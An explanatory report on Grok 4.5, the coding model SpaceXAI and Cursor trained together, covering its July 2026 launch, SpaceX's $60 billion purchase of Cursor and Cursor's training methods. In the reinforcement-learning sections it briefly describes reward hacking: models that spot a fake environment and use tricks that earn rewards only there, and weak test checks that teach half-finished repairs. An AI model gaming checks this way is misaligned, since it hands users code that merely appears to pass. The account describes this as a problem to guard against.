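# The First Coding Model Built Jointly by SpaceXAI and Cursor

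## What did SpaceXAI and Cursor plan to release in July 2026?

On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5, the first AI model they built together. It is designed for programming and office work. SpaceXAI is the AI unit of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers hand parts of their work to an AI.

The plan became public on Tuesday 7 July, when The Information, a technology news site, reported on a staff memo about a first joint model. The site said the launch could come as soon as Wednesday, after a delay to make the model more efficient. Reuters summarised the report the same day. Its article, which CNA published as *SpaceXAI plans to launch new model with Cursor as soon as Wednesday*, says the companies expect the model to process information quickly. That speed would let it compete "in some respects" with two leading models, Opus 4.8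 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

That promise is narrower than it sounds, because the model is said to be competitive on the basis of its speed, and a much faster model could solve fewer problems than a rival and still compete with it "in some respects". It is unclear whether that phrase comes from the memo, from The Information's summary of it, or from Reuters, which was summarising The Information. By Wednesday morning the qualification was less prominent. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model* opened with a memo that "pits" the model against the two rivals, though it also warned readers that the memo was "a claim, not a benchmark".

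The memo did not name the model, according to The Next Web, and none of the press accounts gives a test score or a price. Outsiders therefore could not check the comparison with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or tell what the extra efficiency would be worth to a customer.

The timing of the delay is also unclear. Reuters wrote that the companies "had pushed back plans to launch the model earlier this week", which can be read in two ways. The Next Web took it to mean that the companies decided on the delay early that week, so the launch slipped by a day or two. The Italian news agency Adnkronos, in its article *Elon Musk*, took it to mean that they had moved the launch into that week from an earlier date.

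Reuters could not verify the report. Neither company answered its first request for comment, and Reuters later reported that Cursor had declined to comment. Wednesday's events confirmed the date and the partners, the parts of the report that outsiders could check.

### How the unnamed model became Grok 4.5

Before the launch, an outsider could have guessed that the model would be called either Grok or Composer. SpaceXAI's models are all called Grok, and Musk had spoken of an unreleased Grok that customers were testing. Cursor called its own coding models Composer, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, had told customers that Cursor had trained a new model from scratch on Colossus, Musk's group of AI supercomputers in and around Memphis. Truell said it would compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web mentioned both Grok and Composer but did not say which line the new model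 would belong to.

Before the release, Adnkronos linked Grok 4.5 to the model SpaceXAI had trained with Cursor. Musk had written on X that customers in the test programme liked Grok 4.5 and that SpaceXAI would now open it to the public. Adnkronos gave the release day as Thursday, one day too late. It also cited a June statement from SpaceX that SpaceXAI had spent recent months training a model with Cursor, and that the model would soon appear in Cursor and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding tool.

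The two launch posts confirmed that Grok 4.5 was the joint model. In *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), SpaceXAI wrote that it had trained the model "alongside Cursor". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model "that we trained jointly with SpaceXAI". SpaceXAI called it "SpaceXAI's smartest model", and Cursor called it "our most intelligent model". SpaceXAI offered it in Grok Build, in Cursor and through its developer portal, with access in the European Union expected in mid-July. Cursor also kept selling Composer 2.5, a model of a different size, and promised more models of that size.

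Grok 4.5 was probably not the first Cursor model to use SpaceX's hardware, because SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report in April that SpaceX would lend Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train Composer 2.5. But it was the first with both companies named as developers, and Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* later described it as the first model the two built together.

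### The two companies

The model came out two days after SpaceXAI took that name. Musk founded the company as xAI, which bought the social network X in 2025. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026. In May, Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and on 6 July the company's X account announced the new name and logo (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Official filings still used the old name at that point. Articles from before July, and many later ones, therefore use "xAI" for the same organisation. SpaceX itself had been publicly listed only since 12 June.

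Cursor is a code editor made by Anysphere, a company usually also called Cursor. A programmer describes a change in plain English and chooses an AI model, and the editor gives that model access to the project's files. Cursor offers models from other companies alongside its own Composer, so it is a customer of companies it competes with. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about a day after news broke of Cursor's partnership with SpaceX. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) quoted Truell praising the new model as "noticeably smarter and more persistent" than the one before. Eleven weeks later, Cursor and SpaceXAI had a rival to GPT-5.5 on sale.

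SpaceXAI and Cursor were still separate companies on launch day. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and The Information's launch coverage called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". Some outlets misreported the status of the deal. Axios' *Scoop* described the purchase as complete, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) said the companies were still deciding whether to go ahead with it.

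### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the week of the launch

Both models in the memo came from companies that lead the market for AI coding tools, and both would soon seem slightly dated.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 as an upgrade to its flagship model, with better coding at the same price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) noted that it still trailed Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not on general sale. Opus 4.8 led a prominent ranking of AI models for about a week, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it.

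Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's first month. Anthropic released it on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. Through 7 July, most paying subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy usage credits to use it.

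So the included access to Fable 5 ended on the day The Information reported the memo. This makes Opus 4.8 a more sensible comparison than it first appears. It was no longer the best model Anthropic sold, but from 8 July it was probably the best one many subscribers could use without paying extra.

In April, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5, from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, first overall, slightly ahead of models from Anthropic and Google (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI had a successor, GPT-5.6, ready by July, but the US government had asked the company to limit it to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government then relented, and OpenAI scheduled the wide release for Thursday 9 July. On the day of the memo, two days before that date, GPT-5.5 was still the newest OpenAI model that ordinary customers could buy.

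Axios reported that at the launch SpaceXAI claimed to beat some Anthropic and OpenAI models on speed, price and performance, though not the largest and latest ones, and that Musk expected to pass those soon. Musk compared the model once to an "Opus-class model", without giving a version number, and another time, in a quote published by The Information, to Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, the model in the memo. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its product page *Claude Opus 5.5*.

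### How a coding model works

What it would take for one coding model to be "competitive" with another is easier to see with a small job in hand. SpaceXAI's launch post contains one. It is a sample request for programmers who want to call Grok 4.5 from their own software, and in it the user wants the model to find, fix and explain the bug in this line of JavaScript:

`function median(a){a.sort();return a[a.length/2]}`

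The median of a list of numbers is the middle number when the list is in order of size, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even number of entries. The median of 10, 9, 2 is 9. JavaScript's plain `sort()` compares entries as text, so it puts 10 before 2, and the order becomes 10, 2, 9. The function then divides the length of the list, 3, by two and looks for the entry at position 1.5. That position doesn't exist, so the result is `undefined`.

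If a programmer notices only the second fault and rounds 1.5 down to 1, the function returns 2, because JavaScript counts positions from 0 and position 1 holds the number 2. That is arguably worse than before, since a wrong number is harder to notice than a missing one. The line's third fault is that it mishandles lists of even length. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the original function returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

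A *language model* is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. These pieces are called *tokens*. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and the line of JavaScript above contains perhaps fifteen or twenty of them. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers inside the model, called *parameters*, which are adjusted during training. Cursor writes that Grok 4.5 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for any one token. It therefore takes less computation to run than its full size would suggest.

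Companies charge for models by the token. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* explains that input tokens are the text or code a user sends and output tokens are what the model generates in response. Current models usually write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and this counts as output. Two models might produce the same corrected `median` function, one after 200 tokens of reasoning and the other after 2,000. The first would normally be cheaper at equal prices per token and faster at equal speed per token. "Efficiency" in the memo could refer to the number of tokens the model needs, the rate at which the computers produce them, or both, and the press accounts do not specify which. On launch day, Musk claimed both, calling the model "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost".

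A model can handle a single line of code in one reply. In a real project, though, the `median` function might be in one of thousands of files, and other parts of the program might rely on its faulty results. A *coding agent* is a model that works through such a job in steps. It searches the project for the function and everything that uses it, writes a small test with the list 10, 9, 2, runs the test, gets `undefined`, changes the code and runs the test again.

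The model only produces text. When it needs to run a test, it writes a request, and another program, called the *harness*, runs the test and returns the result as new input. The harness also supplies the model's standing instructions and determines which tools are available. Cursor is a harness, as are SpaceXAI's Grok Build, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A good model can do badly in a poor harness. If it can't run a test, it has to find the sorting fault by reasoning alone, and it may well stop at the half-repair that returns 2.

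Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, consists of real problems that people reported in software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Terminal-Bench tests models on long jobs on a computer's command line, according to OpenAI. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

The value of a benchmark score depends on the checks used to produce it. If a benchmark included the `median` bug and checked each repair only with the list 3, 1, 2, the half-repair would pass. Single digits sort the same way as text or as numbers, so the check would miss the sorting fault, and a three-item list can't reveal the fault with even lengths. The same repair would fail if the benchmark also checked the list 10, 9, 2.

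The harness and the amount of reasoning testers allow affect the result too. In SpaceXAI's launch charts, Grok 4.5 is ahead of Opus 4.8 on one version of the DeepSWE test, where each model ran in its own maker's harness, but behind it on the next version, where all models ran in the same harness. The tasks may also have changed between versions, so the harness may not fully explain the difference. With these results, a memo could truthfully call Grok 4.5 competitive with Opus 4.8, even though a critic could point to the version on which it lost.

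A model acquires its abilities in stages, and the first and broadest is *pretraining*. The model predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. A model trained on a lot of JavaScript will have processed many functions like `median`. It will tend to continue `a.sort(` with the short piece of code that makes JavaScript compare entries as numbers, because careful programmers write it there. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, with records of how developers and coding agents work on real projects.

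Prediction alone teaches a model what code usually looks like, and a lot of code is wrong. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the model attempts whole tasks, and an automatic check or another model grades each attempt. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including every file the model opens and every command it runs. Weak checks do more harm in reinforcement learning than in a benchmark. If the only test is the list 3, 1, 2, the half-repair gets full marks, and the model learns to make half-repairs.

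Good tasks with reliable checks are therefore valuable, but Cursor found that a model stops learning from a task once it can solve it easily. Its engineers had to design problems that even the best existing models failed. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.5 on hundreds of thousands of tasks, and a single rollout could run for many hours. Training on that scale takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which Cursor did not have. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX in April, it wrote that a shortage of computing power had been holding its training back.

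## Why did the two companies build a model together?

Cursor wanted chips to train a strong model of its own because its main suppliers had become its competitors. xAI, as SpaceX's AI unit was still called in the spring of 2026, ran one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, but developers were using its models less and less.

### Cursor's suppliers became its competitors

Michael Truell and three classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022 and launched the Cursor editor in March 2023. By the end of 2025, the company's revenue was over a billion dollars. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026), a Business Insider profile, describes how heavily the company relied on Anthropic as it grew. When a programmer chose Claude in Cursor, Cursor was in effect reselling Anthropic's product. One employee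 said that at one point in Cursor's early days, Cursor brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

Then Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code. Its executives had privately told Cursor's leaders that this was more of a research effort than a commercial push, according to a person familiar with the discussions. By February 2026, Claude Code had a *run rate* (a year's revenue at the current pace) of $2.5 billion, compared with about $2 billion for Cursor.

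A reseller struggles to compete with its own supplier on price. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses tokens that cost the reseller $25. The reseller has a negative gross margin, losing $5 on that customer before paying any staff. The supplier only has to cover the cost of running its own model, so it can offer more usage for the same $20. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) listed pressure on margins among Cursor's problems. Anthropic could also stop supplying Cursor. It had cut off Windsurf, another AI coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI.

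On 5 January 2026, Truell called the staff to what one employee called an "emergency" meeting and announced that Cursor needed to build its own AI model. He told employees to cancel unnecessary meetings and be ready to change teams that week. Cursor then compared its pricing at length with that of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and met its largest customers to reassure them. The first Composer had already come out in 2025, although Goel and Rollet place Composer's launch after this meeting. Truell was presumably asking for a more ambitious model, one good enough that Cursor's customers could do without Claude.

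By ordinary standards, Cursor had plenty of money. It had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the document SpaceX had to file before selling shares to the public. In April, Cursor was in talks to raise another $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). It dropped those talks because of the SpaceX deal.

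Chips for a large training run are expensive even on that scale. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 of them from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,850 per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would cost $2.3 billion a year, most of what Cursor had in the bank. Cursor described itself as "bottlenecked by compute" and wrote that each increase in computing power had so far given it a more capable model.

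### xAI had the chips but trailed in coding

At a conference in early 2026, Musk admitted that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and xAI aimed to catch up by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. The title quotes a March post on X in which Musk announced that he was rebuilding the company from its foundations.

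Musk had started xAI with eleven co-founders about three years earlier, but by mid-March 2026 only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained. Six had left since January. According to The Indian Express, the latest two, Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai, reportedly left after Musk complained that xAI's coding tools were less effective than Claude Code and Codex. Musk also brought in employees from SpaceX and Tesla to evaluate xAI's staff and dismiss those who performed poorly.

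xAI still had just over 5,000 employees, slightly more than Anthropic. It seems to have been short of people with experience of building a successful coding product, and it recruited two of them from Cursor a month before the companies became partners. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg had led product engineering there. At xAI they reported directly to Musk.

Developers, meanwhile, were turning to other models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers call models from many companies, xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week at their peak in late 2025 but only 0.6 trillion by April 2026. Tunguz attributes this 90% fall to competition from Chinese and American models. The figures exclude what customers buy from xAI directly, so they can't show how much business xAI lost overall. But OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so the figures are a reasonable guide to what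 developers choose when they aren't tied to a supplier.

All this was costing a lot of money as SpaceX prepared to sell shares. Its AI business lost $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025, The Decoder reported from the company's filing.

SpaceX told prospective investors that it hoped to get from Cursor a way to put its models in front of programmers and data on how programmers work with AI, such as their prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure a program. Public code mostly shows finished work. If a programmer rejects the half-repaired `median` function that returns 2 and asks again, an editor like Cursor can record the failed attempt, the complaint and the version that finally worked. A model could learn more from that sequence than from the finished function alone.

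Tunguz divides the market into three layers: computing power, models and distribution, meaning access to customers. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each own all three. This overstates what Anthropic owned, since it was renting chips from SpaceX within weeks, but the scheme fits the two partners well. xAI had the computing power, Cursor had the customers, and both had models, though neither Grok nor Composer led the rankings.

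### What they signed in April

SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership on 21 April 2026. There were two contracts, although most coverage treated the partnership as a single deal. A compute agreement, signed on 19 April, covered the work on AI models. An option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor later. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Cursor's law firm, also distinguishes the option from the partnership.

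Under the compute agreement, SpaceX provided chips, and Cursor contributed staff, data, prompts, code and know-how. The companies would work together to improve Grok and "potentially" develop new models. Each kept the technology it already owned, along with any improvements to it. They would jointly own any models they developed together, and either could change, license or sell such a model without owing the other a share of the proceeds.

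Training could start four months before the merger closed because SpaceX did not need to own Cursor to lend it chips or work with its engineers. The merger itself had to wait for regulatory approval and other conditions. If the companies had stayed separate, the contract would have allowed either one to keep selling a joint model.

It is less clear how those rules applied to Grok 4.5. Both companies owned it if it counted as a jointly developed model, but it belonged to SpaceX if it counted as an improvement to Grok. Cursor said the two companies trained it jointly, which suggests the first reading, while the model's name suggests the second. The question could have mattered a great deal if the purchase had fallen through after the July launch.

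The option agreement set the price at $60 billion, payable in SpaceX shares if SpaceX had gone public by then. SpaceX alone could decide whether to buy. Cursor also accepted exclusivity obligations, although SpaceX's filing does not specify them.

In return, Cursor would receive a payment if SpaceX backed out. The option agreement set a termination fee of $1.5 billion, and the compute agreement added $8.5 billion, which SpaceX called a "deferred services fee" in its filing. Together they make up the $10 billion that SpaceX had described in April as payment for the joint work, more than three times Cursor's total assets of $3.1 billion.

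Accounts of these terms differ. Goel and Rollet write that SpaceX would owe the money if either side decided not to proceed, and that the $8.5 billion would come as free computing power. SpaceX described both amounts as fees payable in cash once it was a public company. If Cursor terminated the agreement itself, it could claim the fees only if SpaceX had committed a material breach.

The news surprised many Cursor employees, because Truell had talked about building the company for the long term. *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reports that Truell told employees the potential merger was "a big risk, or a big bet", and credits the line to Goel and Rollet. But in their profile, a former employee recalls Truell saying it while dismissing talk of an acquisition, so the bet he meant was staying independent.

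### From option to ownership

Waiting until after its stock-market listing suited SpaceX because it could then pay with shares that had a public price. It listed on 12 June, offering 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026). Including extra shares sold under an option in the offering, it raised a record $86.2 billion.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) had pointed to a purchase in July. Under the terms in SpaceX's filing, the period for using the option would begin seven trading days after the share offering. But SpaceX announced on Tuesday 16 June, two trading days after the listing, that it was exercising the option, so the two sides had presumably agreed to move sooner. The joint model was still three weeks from release, so if its quality influenced the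 decision, SpaceX was relying on results that outsiders had not seen.

SpaceX's share price was then more than 50% above the offer price of $135. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". The deal's price was fixed at $60 billion, so SpaceX could pay it with fewer shares when each share was worth more. It would have had to issue about 444 million shares at the offer price, but only about 296 million at 50% above it.

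But SpaceX could not lock in the June price, because the terms in its filing based the number of shares on the average price over the seven trading days before completion. The purchase took effect on 14 August, and SpaceX issued about 389 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). If those shares made up the whole payment, their average price was about $154. SpaceX therefore issued roughly 30% more shares than it would have at the mid-June price, but fewer than it would have at the offer price.

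Cursor's reason for the partnership had barely changed by then. In its statement on the completion, it said that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run (quoted in Verdict, 2026). The same day, five weeks after Grok 4.5 went on sale, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

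### Was Cursor worth $60 billion?

The case for the price depends mainly on how fast Cursor was growing. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, published two days after the April announcement, Granda (2026) calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's run rate of $2 billion. Granda called that "rich but not irrational", partly because the funding round Cursor was negotiating implied a multiple of 25. By mid-June, Forbes had reported that Cursor's revenue had doubled in three months to $4 billion. On that figure, the price was only 15 times revenue.

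These multiples probably make Cursor look too cheap, because some of its revenue went straight to Anthropic and other suppliers to pay for tokens. A dollar of Cursor's sales was therefore worth less than a dollar earned by a company that runs its own models. SpaceX didn't use sales to justify the price. It wrote in its filing that Cursor "has historically earned some revenue" and warned that this could change significantly after a purchase. Most of the price would appear on SpaceX's balance sheet as *goodwill*, the amount paid above the value of the assets a buyer can separately identify.

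The real cost also depends on what SpaceX's shares were worth. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, an analysis of the June announcement, put their fair value at $62 a share, less than half the offer price, and lowered its earlier estimate only slightly because of the deal. If $62 was right, the 389 million shares SpaceX issued were worth about $24 billion. An investor who agreed with Morningstar could think $60 billion was far too much for Cursor and still conclude that SpaceX had made a good trade. Cursor's shareholders would have accepted overpriced shares that they could not freely resell at first.

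Granda objected mainly to SpaceX's overall spending on AI. SpaceX had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, and Granda saw no clear path for it to catch up with the leading companies. According to the note, SpaceX would not have needed to pay an outside team to train coding models on its hardware if its own models had been competitive. Musk's statements in March support that view. Granda also asked whether the money would be better spent on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

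SpaceX also rented out its chips. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the company's AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic and Google, but that rivals' software still overshadowed SpaceX's own. SpaceX maintained that it had enough capacity for both its customers and its own models.

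The compute agreement makes the purchase harder to justify, because it already gave SpaceX access to Cursor's data, know-how and some of its staff. Walking away would have cost $10 billion, so buying Cursor cost an extra $50 billion, much of which paid for making that access permanent. Permanence had some value, since an independent Cursor could have sold itself to a competitor, probably along with its rights in any jointly owned model. But it is doubtful that this protection and Cursor's customers were together worth $50 billion, at least if SpaceX's shares were worth their market price. The partnership is much easier to defend, because each company supplied something the other could not quickly get elsewhere.

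SpaceX's ownership could even reduce Cursor's value. Granda thought Cursor's greatest strength was that customers could use whichever company's model worked best, and warned that SpaceX might push them towards Grok. Cursor's other suppliers might also cut it off now that it belonged to a competitor. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf merely for negotiating with a competitor.

Granda described the deal as a bet that computing power was limiting the product's success. That was plausible for Cursor, whose models had improved each time it used more computing power. But a shortage of computing power cannot be the whole explanation for xAI, which had far more chips than Cursor and still trailed in coding.

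## What training methods did Cursor bring?

xAI may have lacked more than chips, and one likely gap was experience in turning a general model into a good coding agent. Cursor had been doing that since 2025 and had published much of its method. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) covers everything from the choice of a starting model to the final scores. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes what the company changed for the next version in May.

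These two documents are the best public evidence of what Cursor could contribute to Grok 4.5, but Cursor has confirmed only some of those contributions for the joint model. In May, it expected the larger model it was training with SpaceXAI to benefit from their "combined data and training techniques". Its launch post for Grok 4.5 mentioned Cursor's own data, RL in realistic environments and AI agents that build those environments, all of which have precedents in Composer. The post did not mention the length penalty, the self-written summaries or the textual feedback explained below. This omission is only weak evidence that the partners left them out, because the post is a three-minute read for customers.

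### A borrowed starting point

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download and train further. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion, about 3%, for each token.

Cursor compared Kimi with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on three tests. The first was a quiz about software libraries, built from cases where an earlier Composer model had needed to look something up. In the second, the models had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well they predicted the text of Cursor's private code. Kimi came first only on the quiz, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek came first on the other two tests. Cursor said it chose Kimi for its strong overall performance and its efficiency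 on Cursor's systems. Given the test results, efficiency may have been the deciding factor.

Cursor ignored the candidates' scores on coding-agent benchmarks. It wrote that RL changes coding-agent abilities so much that early scores poorly predict how the finished model will perform.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said Cursor had not begun with pretraining because learning to do it first would have delayed giving customers a useful model for a very long time. Cursor worked backwards from the later stages of training: Composer 1 relied on RL, Composer 2 added continued pretraining, and Cassano hoped that later versions would have a base model of Cursor's own. So when Cursor joined the project with SpaceXAI, it was strong in the late stages of training but apparently had little experience of pretraining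 at this scale, which xAI had done for its Grok models.

### More practice at predicting code

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, training the model to predict the next token, mostly in code. It used most of the computation on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, which helps with large projects, and a brief final phase trained the model on selected coding tasks.

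It isn't obvious that this should produce a better agent. Cassano says a model at this stage learns libraries and common patterns, but not how to tell correct code from incorrect code. The benefit might disappear once RL begins.

Cursor checked this on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same RL run. It measured prediction error by *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss for a token is 0.69 if $p$ is 0.5 and 0.22 if $p$ is 0.8. The copies with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

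Three copies of one small model are weak evidence about a model more than thirty times its size, but the finding is still useful because measuring loss takes far less compute than a large RL run. It also suggests that Cursor's trillions of tokens of relevant text could have helped the joint model before RL started, since a model that gets better at predicting code may also become a better agent.

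During this stage Cursor also trained a few extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The full model then checks those predictions together, which is quicker than generating each token separately. This made Composer 2 faster to run, while the full model still determined the output.

### Rollouts in a copy of the product

The next stage was RL, in which Cursor tried to make each rollout as similar as possible to a real session in its editor. The model worked in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, and Cursor ran a second copy of its servers to support features such as code search. Each rollout had its own virtual computer, and one cluster could hold hundreds of thousands of these computers. All traffic to the internet passed through a filter.

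One reason for this effort is that a model trained with slightly different tools will make mistakes with the real ones. Cassano gave another reason in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that models can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then use tricks that earn rewards only there. SpaceXAI could have copied the idea of training inside the harness without any help, but not Cursor's servers or its records of what customers ask for.

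For each task, Cursor ran a group of rollouts and compared their scores with one another. It did not publish the group size. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during these rollouts, gave 16 and 128 as examples of how many tries a system might use.

Suppose four attempts to repair the `median` function from the first section score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75. Each success is 0.25 above it and the failure is 0.75 below it, so training makes the first three attempts more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Tasks therefore stop being useful once a model can solve them every time, which is why Cursor shifted to harder ones as training went on.

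A common version of this method also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, but Cursor left out that step. To see why, suppose all four repairs work but one loses 0.02 for clumsy style, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The clumsy repair is only 0.015 below the average, but division would turn that shortfall into 1.73, the same as the failed repair in the first group would get. Training would then discourage working code with a small flaw as strongly as code that doesn't work.

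Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best result over many tries both rose during RL training. The rise in the best result suggests that the model gained some new solutions, though the evidence comes from Cursor's own tasks. Some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find, which should raise the average score but not the best result.

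### Training without waiting

Cursor used *asynchronous* RL, in which the chips that run the model and the chips that adjust its parameters both work continuously. Rollouts take minutes or longer. If the two groups took turns, with one waiting for a whole batch to finish and the other waiting for the new parameters, Dzhulgakov estimates that about half of the hardware would be idle at any time.

The drawback is that a finished rollout may come from an older version of the model than the one in training. Cursor reduced the delay by sending out new parameters after every training step, which the machines could load mid-rollout. A full copy was about a terabyte, but a single step changes the parameters very little, so Cursor sent only the differences, a few gigabytes.

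This also let Cursor use clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the machines doing the training. Cursor needed them because large single clusters were hard to find, and Cassano said the company had tens of thousands of chips where the big labs had millions. It also used chips that served customers at busier times of day. Colossus would have made much of this improvisation unnecessary, but keeping both groups of chips busy saves money on any cluster, and saves more on larger ones.

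Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.5 cause another problem. For each token, Kimi selects 8 of its 384 *experts*, which are blocks of parameters. Two computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, which can change which experts are selected. The training software might then adjust an expert that the rollout didn't use. Cursor had the machines that ran the rollouts record which experts they used, so that the training software could use the same ones.

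### Tasks longer than the model's memory

A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. For Composer 2 it was 200,000 tokens, according to Cassano. A long job can produce far more than that in file contents, test results and reasoning. Most harnesses then drop the oldest text or ask a model for a summary, and either method can lose a detail that matters later.

Cursor made the summaries part of training, using a process Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the text reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues with only that summary and some notes on its plan and remaining tasks. This may happen several times on a hard job.

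The whole chain gets a single reward at the end, which applies to the summaries as well as the code. If a summary doesn't mention that `median` still fails on lists of even length, the attempt will probably fail, and training will make summaries like that less likely without anyone having to define a good summary in advance.

For comparison, Cursor also tested an ordinary summarising prompt that ran to thousands of tokens and listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to keep. Its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush report that these shorter summaries halved the errors caused by condensing the text, whether the model summarised after 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

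Cursor gives the example of a Terminal-Bench task in which the model had to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. An early version of Composer 2 solved it in 170 turns. In one summary, the model reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 while keeping enough detail for a human programmer to take over. It noted that no picture had appeared yet, where the program stopped and what to try next.

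*CompactionRL* (2026) offers some support from outside Cursor, as it also trained models to work through shortened contexts during RL. The open model GLM-4.5-Air gained 7.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A smaller model gained 5.5 and 6.8 points, respectively. The method was then used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. So the technique probably works beyond Cursor's product, which makes it a plausible choice for Grok 4.5, whose rollouts could run for many hours.

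### The length penalty

A model that earns rewards only for correct answers has no reason to be brief. It might read thirty files before changing one line, and the customer would pay for every token. A fixed charge for each extra step would fix that but could also teach the model to give up early on hard jobs. Cursor chose a charge that rises more and more slowly:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

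Here $x$ measures the effort in a rollout. It is a weighted mix of the tokens the model writes for reasoning, tool requests and its final message, the tokens returned by tools, and the number of tool calls and turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The penalty grows with effort at a rate of $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which equals 1 when $x = 0$ and shrinks as $x$ grows. Training subtracts the penalty from the reward.

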